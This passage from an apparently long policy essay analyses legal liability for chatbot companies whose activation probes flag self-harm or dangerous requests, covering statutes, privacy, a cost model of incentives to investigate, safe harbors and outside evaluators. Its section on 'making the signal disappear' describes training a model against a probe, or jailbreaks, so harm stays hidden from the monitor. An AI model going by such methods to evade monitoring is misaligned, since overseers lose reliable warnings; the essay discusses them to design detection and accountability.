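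The duty to refer users depends on what they express. A good text filter could satisfy it, and a user in despair who asked only about medication doses has arguably expressed nothing that would trigger it. A company could choose to use a probe, but it would need good evidence that the probe worked. If the company had no protocol, the user's family could sue under the statute and would also have a stronger negligence claim, because California presumes negligence when a defendant violates a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent.

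California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly concern catastrophes. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so one suicide would not qualify. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a developer promised in its framework to use probes on a model's activations to detect weapons requests, and then switched them off, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

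Kierans and colleagues explain that the EU presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents, including deaths that an AI system directly or indirectly causes. The developer would probably have to report the user's death once it learned that the chatbot had played a part, but this duty doesn't require it to search every conversation for users in danger. The EU's rules on high-risk systems usually don't apply to a general chatbot, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

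### Privacy and false flags

Lange acknowledges that an obligation to know gives developers more power over users, because developers must observe users more closely. Bank monitoring shows how widely the government may then use the information. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that officials searched the government's database of financial records 63.9 million times in a year without warrants. Flagged conversations would be much more intimate than financial records. If the chatbot company kept its second-stage flags for five years, as banks keep their reports, it would hold about 166,000 files, including some 18,000 on people who had never been in danger.

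A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The law could require companies to offer help automatically without reporting to the government, forbid other uses of the scores, and require companies to delete false flags quickly. In the United States, requiring companies to search conversations and report users to the police could also raise a constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment limits searches that private companies carry out for the government.

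In the EU, a score for suicidal thoughts would probably count as health data, which companies can process only on limited grounds. One of those grounds is a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects people's rights, so a company with a statutory duty to monitor might be in a safer legal position than one that monitored voluntarily.

Wrongly flagged users also need a way to object. Bank customers can't correct a suspicious activity report because the bank isn't allowed to tell them about it. Secrecy makes sense when a warning would help a criminal escape, but not when the aim is to offer help. A chatbot company could tell users why they are seeing a crisis message and let them dismiss it.

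It is harder to decide whether wrongly flagged users should be able to sue. If the company had full protection from such suits, as banks have, it would have little reason to avoid flagging too many people, but with no protection it would be reluctant to act on any uncertain flag. Protecting the company only when it responds reasonably and in good faith seems the best compromise.

### Small companies and open models

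A uniform duty would be hardest on small companies, because building a monitor may cost them more than it saves. The law could exempt them or let them rely on harm scores from their model's developer.

When a company downloads an open model, the developer can't see the conversations and the company can remove any safeguard. Konrad, Adam and colleagues argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) that each use of such a model should have its own named deployer who is responsible for it. The developer could still help by publishing a probe with the model. For the small Gemma model, a linear probe on one layer would contain only 2,561 numbers. But the deployer would have to retest the probe after any further training of the model. Lange excludes open models that people run themselves from the fiduciary proposal. It would make little sense to require someone who runs a chatbot alone at home to monitor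 their own conversations.

### Whether the law should require probes

A law that specifically required probes could quickly become outdated and might reward companies for using bad ones. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested mostly reacted to trigger words, yet a company that ran one would comply with such a law. It would be better to require a level of performance and let companies choose the method. But somebody would have to write and update the tests that measure performance, and companies may tune their monitors to pass them.

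Konrad and colleagues object more generally to relying on a model's internals. Society lets surgeons operate without understanding how their brains produce each decision, relying instead on examinations, monitoring of results and the power to stop them from practicing. They want AI in sensitive fields to need similar approval for each specific use, with independent checks, monitoring after release, a responsible party, and ways to appeal and to withdraw approval. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal representations revealed hazards and how well its output reflected them.

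This is a good argument against approving a chatbot merely because somebody has inspected its activations, but a poor one against monitoring them, because a monitor is most useful when the activations contain a warning that the model's reply doesn't reflect. Konrad and colleagues also treat monitoring after release as essential, and note that it is often missing. In one review, only 9% of the documents for FDA-approved AI medical devices included a prospective study of the device's performance after release.

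A regulator can also test how well a probe performs in use, as it can with a text filter. If a text filter finds the same users as the probe without raising more false alarms, lawmakers have no reason to make the company build a probe as well.

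## Whether liability would discourage companies from looking

A developer deciding whether to build a self-harm monitor will probably ask its lawyers. They may point out that every flag could become evidence against the company, and that without a monitor there would be no flags. If companies face more liability when they monitor than when they don't, holding them liable for harm signals could leave users less safe.

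Ramakrishnan makes the strongest version of this objection, applying it to every kind of liability for harm, including rules that don't depend on knowledge. Companies with risky products already have commercial reasons not to test them, because bad results attract unwelcome attention, and lawsuits add to those reasons. A company that investigates can cite its diligence as proof of reasonable care, but its files may also help plaintiffs prove that the product hurt them and that the company knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. Once a company has some bad evidence, it has a reason not to study it closely or tell anyone.

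Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products. Regulators can demand tests from car and chemical makers, but AI developers face much less regulation. Most of the relevant experts and technology are inside frontier AI companies, so society relies on those companies to discover dangers that nobody understands well yet. Harm signals are an extreme case because outsiders can't read a closed model's activations unless its developer lets them, whereas anyone can buy a ladder and test it.

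### Written warnings

Casper's post *The 6D effect* explains that plaintiffs can usually obtain a company's emails, and that the company is much more likely to lose if those emails show it knew of the risk. Some companies therefore avoid discussing dangers in writing. But this also gives employees some power, because a single email about a risk makes the company more likely to lose a lawsuit if it ignores that risk. Casper advises employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing.

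Casper's examples include the Ford Pinto and the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. The company managing the tower had ignored fire safety warnings, and a large settlement followed. A third example, a class action over long-lasting chemicals (PFAS), is weaker because a federal appeals court ordered its dismissal in 2023.

A monitor's log is also a written warning, but no employee has to decide to send it. Managers who dislike written warnings can ask staff to phone instead of email, but they can stop a monitor from creating records only by turning off its logging or the monitor itself.

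*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall) identifies four ways that companies manage information about risks, based on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. The examples in the table apply these practices to a chatbot company.

| Practice | What a chatbot company might do |
|---|---|
| Influence what research happens | Never test whether the model answers requests that its activations mark as harmful |
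| Control who sees the results | Send a pilot's results to lawyers but not to the safety team |
| Shape how far people trust the results | Publicize the probe's false alarms but not its successes |
| Avoid acknowledging the risk | Call every result preliminary |

### What companies have done

The best evidence about documentation comes from data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a breach, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Some lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing. One explained that a client who received nine recommendations and followed three would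 be in trouble if one of the other six would have stopped the next attack.

Investigators thought this made it harder for companies to learn from breaches and for technical staff to argue for better security. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) also found that most participating lawyers discouraged formal reports or written remedies. The two studies share researchers and apparently many interviews, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

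Fear of lawsuits seemed to have less effect on whether companies looked for weaknesses before a breach. Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed considered the danger that companies would avoid looking more theoretical than real, because preventing a breach was worth far more than avoiding a document that could look bad in a lawsuit. Lawyers did sometimes tone down alarming assessments.

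This is only partly reassuring for harm signals. A hacked company is itself a victim, so it has a strong reason to look for weaknesses even if nobody can sue, whereas a chatbot company may lose little when a user is hurt unless a court or the public holds it responsible.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would reward companies for looking for harm signals in their models. Cyber insurers often relied on questionnaires that revealed little about a client's security, and set most premiums by revenue or industry. They did more to limit their clients' liability than to reduce the risk of attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that AI insurers could similarly demand symbolic safeguards. A probe that mostly reacts to trigger words could be one such safeguard.

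Social media is a closer comparison because the people who say they were hurt are users. Facebook, now Meta, hired social scientists more than a decade ago to study its effects on users (Vanian, 2026, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*). In March 2026, Meta lost trials in New Mexico and Los Angeles. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified at both trials, told Vanian that Meta's internal findings seemed to contradict its public image. A company can avoid that contradiction by doing less research or by being more honest in public.

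Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that, according to recently unredacted documents, Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health. That doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits was the reason. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a Meta analyst gave a Tennessee jury a different reason for keeping research private. The analyst said a leak had shown how people would misrepresent the research, a concern that would remain even if liability were abolished.

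A judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's counsel had advised researchers to "remove" and "block" research specifically to limit the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. She ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect that advice, because there was probable cause to think Meta had sought it to obscure its liability or commit fraud.

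Federal judges in California have been more protective. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that messages in which Meta's in-house lawyers urged changes to a slide deck were privileged (Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). But in August the chief judge refused to let Meta use privilege to broadly block a former researcher's testimony that Meta's lawyers had interfered with his work (Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*, 2026). A developer that involves lawyers in its probe research therefore can't be confident that the results will stay secret.

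### A small model of the choice

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a chatbot has a defect that makes it answer certain disguised requests for dangerous instructions. Left unfixed, the defect will cause $40 million of harm. A search costs c and always finds the defect if it exists. Fixing it costs $5 million and prevents all the harm.

If the company looks and fixes what it finds, its expected cost is 0.3 × $5 million + c, or $1.5 million + c. If it doesn't look, the expected harm is 0.3 × $40 million, or $12 million. For society, looking is worthwhile if c is less than $10.5 million. The company's own decision depends on how much of the $12 million it expects to pay.

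| Liability rule | Company's expected cost if it doesn't look | When looking is cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it actually knew | $0 | Never |
| Liable half the time if ignorant | $6 million | If c is below $4.5 million |
| Strict liability, every harm traced to the model | $12 million | If c is below $10.5 million |
| Strict liability, one harm in ten traced to the model | $1.2 million | Never |

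A rule that makes companies liable only if they have actual knowledge of a problem gives them a reason not to look for one. Even if looking were free, the company would expect to spend $1.5 million on repairs that it could otherwise avoid.

The second rule resembles negligence, with juries deciding half the time that an ignorant company should have looked. It gives companies a reason to run fairly cheap searches, and running a probe over test conversations would probably cost far less than $4.5 million. Ordinary negligence may be enough for that kind of test.

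Strict liability gives the company the right incentive if victims can trace every harm. If they can trace only one in ten, the company has no reason to look for defects, or to fix one it knows about. The repair costs $5 million, while leaving the defect alone costs it an expected $4 million. Punitive damages could make the company fix known defects, but they wouldn't give it a reason to look for unknown ones.

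Some harms are much easier for victims to trace than others. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his devices, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn which model, if any, helped the attacker. Strict liability would therefore give companies more reason to look for harm signals in cases like Raine's than in cases of hacking.

The company can also affect how easily victims trace a harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model, despite the greater risk of misuse. If the developer runs the model itself, its logs may show who used it for an attack, but if attackers run their own copies, victims will struggle to prove which model they used. Because victims must prove causation, the developer has a reason to make the riskier choice. Under negligence, it must also consider whether a jury would find that choice careless. Strict liability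 removes this deterrent, because liability no longer depends on how careful the developer was.

The same applies to a monitor's logs. In the model, if keeping the logs raised the share of traced harms from one in ten to one in two, the expected cost to a strictly liable company that hadn't looked for the defect would rise from $1.2 million to $6 million.

Bankruptcy also limits how much strict liability encourages spending on safety. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Spending $10 million on safety would leave a 1% chance of disaster, and spending $50 million would leave a 0.5% chance. The extra $40 million would avert $1 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $25 million in expected losses, because it can't lose more than it has. Under negligence, the developer would have a stronger reason to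 spend the money, including on looking for defects, because the spending might also persuade a jury that it had been careful.

Finally, research that finds a defect may help competitors. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a supporter of AI liability concedes that liability is a poor way to fund safety research, since others share the benefits. Suppose three developers' models have the same possible defect, and finding it costs $15 million. One search would save society $16.5 million after the cost of repairs, but no developer would pay for it alone, because each would save at most $10.5 million.

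### Making the signal disappear

A company could change the model so that a probe detects fewer harm signals, rather than refusing to look for them. It could choose a design whose activations are harder to read, or train the model until the probe rarely flags anything.

A developer may innocently train a model against a probe, penalizing high scores because it wants fewer harmful replies. But the scores can fall either because the model has become safer or because its activations now represent harm in a way the probe can't detect. The probe's flag count alone can't show which happened.

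The evidence that harm signals can disappear is limited. Some of the jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues tested suppressed the signal, but those jailbreaks changed the prompt rather than the model. The signal largely remained after Zhao and colleagues' retraining, so ordinary retraining may not erase it by accident. Llorente-Saguer found several usable harm directions, which suggests that making one probe fail might leave others working.

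There is no public evidence that a developer has done this to avoid liability. Ramakrishnan's example about downloadable models shows why a company might want harm to be less traceable, but not that any company has acted on that incentive. A model that is hard to read would also cost its developer more to monitor, so many companies would have a good reason not to make one.

An expert with access to the model from before and after training could check whether the training reduced the harm or mostly hid it from the original probe. They would train a new probe on the later version and compare how often each version gave harmful replies. If the original probe's flags had fallen by 90% but harmful replies had fallen by only 10%, and the new probe still detected harm, the training would mostly have hidden the problem. Internal messages showing that the company intended this would be strong evidence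 of willful blindness or conscious disregard.

### Penalties for not investigating

As Ramakrishnan suggests, legislatures could increase the damages a company owes if it failed to investigate. In the model, suppose that victims trace one harm in ten and that looking costs $1 million. Looking and fixing then has an expected cost of $2.5 million, compared with $1.2 million for not looking. Adding about $44 million in damages to the $40 million in compensation would make not looking slightly more expensive than looking and fixing.

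But the company could also look and leave any defect alone, which would cost only $2.2 million. The law would also need to add more than $10 million in damages for ignoring a known defect, perhaps through punitive damages.

Such penalties would also encourage superficial searches. A company could run a weak probe on easy examples, find nothing and keep the report for its defense. A court would have to judge how good the search was, probably with help from experts.

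### Safe harbors

A safe harbor would protect a company from some liability if it monitored competently and reported promptly. It would be most useful when a repair only partly works, as with a self-harm monitor.

Suppose the $5 million repair prevents only half the harm, and a company that knew about the defect must always pay for the rest because its own files prove it knew. Looking then costs the company 0.3 × ($5 million + $20 million) + c, or $7.5 million + c. If courts hold ignorant companies liable half the time, not looking costs it $6 million. The company would save money by not looking, even though a free search would reduce the expected cost to society from $12 million to $7.5 million.

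A safe harbor for companies that look and respond reasonably would cut the company's cost to $1.5 million + c, but victims would bear the remaining $6 million of expected harm. A narrower safe harbor that blocked only punitive damages would be fairer to victims. In this example, though, not looking would still cost the company less unless courts held companies that hadn't looked liable more than 62.5% of the time.

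Negligence law already offers some protection, because a company that took reasonable care isn't liable for harm that still occurs. Kierans and colleagues argue that better documentation can therefore make AI development both safer and cheaper. Following a voluntary framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST, may also help a developer's defense. But no developer can be sure that a jury will find its care reasonable. A statutory safe harbor would provide more certainty, if lawmakers could define good monitoring without protecting companies that run bad probes.

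### Protected reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points to aviation and health care as industries with long experience in safety reporting. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA program. Those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A 2005 federal law keeps many analyses of medical errors confidential if a hospital prepares them for a patient safety organization, though patients can still use their original medical records in court.

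The aviation program is a weak precedent for protecting AI companies from lawsuits, because it mainly protects individuals from government penalties and doesn't stop injured passengers from suing an airline. The hospital rule is a better model. Under a similar rule, if a chatbot company studied why its monitor had missed a user who died, the study would be confidential, but the family could still use all the evidence that would have existed without it, including the conversation, the scores and the log.

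Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar privilege for data breaches. It would cover internal messages and outside experts' reports, and companies would keep it even if they shared the material with insurers or regulators. They would pair it with wider duties to disclose facts about breaches. They would not extend it to security tests done before a breach, partly because they found little evidence that fear of lawsuits was preventing those tests. By the same reasoning, a monitor's scores from before a death should remain available as evidence.

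Schwarcz and colleagues also criticize two federal laws that protect companies when they share information about cyberattacks, because the laws do little to make companies investigate or write down what they find. Protecting companies that report harm signals would have the same weakness, since a company that doesn't monitor its models for these signals would have nothing to report.

The rules would also have to define what counts as an incident. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, wants precisely scoped reporting rules. Its members have an interest in narrow duties, but the point is a good one, because the example company would send about 1,000 false alarms a day if it had to report every flag from its probe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that incident reports need clearer links to concrete measures for reducing risk. A database of missed self-harm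 cases would be useful only if developers used it to improve their monitors.

### Repairs after an injury

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 removes one reason for the chatbot company to delay installing a probe after a user's death. In federal court, that user's family generally couldn't offer the installation as proof of fault.

Rule 407 makes it safer for the company to install the probe after one user's death, but it does not give the same protection if a second user dies later. The probe would already have been in place before the second death, and its flags on that user would be evidence that the company had a warning.

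Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a similar rule for responses to data breaches, and note that it might not cover recommendations that a company never carried out. That limit would worry a chatbot company too. If an engineer's review after the first death proposed five changes and the company made two, the other three might still be used as evidence against it. A privilege for the review would cover those three as well, which is why Schwarcz and colleagues think the strongest protection might combine the rule with a privilege.

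### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator could look for defects that a company would rather not find. But if the evaluator reported only to the company, the findings would create the same legal risk as the company's own research, so the company would have the same reason not to ask for an evaluation.

A company that chooses and pays its evaluators can also influence what they examine. A few of the breach investigators in Schwarcz and colleagues' study said their business depended heavily on keeping certain law firms happy. One investigator's firm trained new case managers to give more weight to the lawyer's wishes than to the hacked company's. AI evaluators are in a similar position, because developers can withdraw their access to the models.

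A law could give outside evaluators a right of access, let a regulator assign them, and require them to send their findings to both the regulator and the company. The evaluators could run their own test conversations through a model, without reading any customer's messages, and report how often it gave harmful help despite a strong harm signal. The developer would then gain much less by refusing to look, because the evaluators would find the defect. But these tests wouldn't identify customers in danger, so the developer would still have to decide whether to monitor real conversations.
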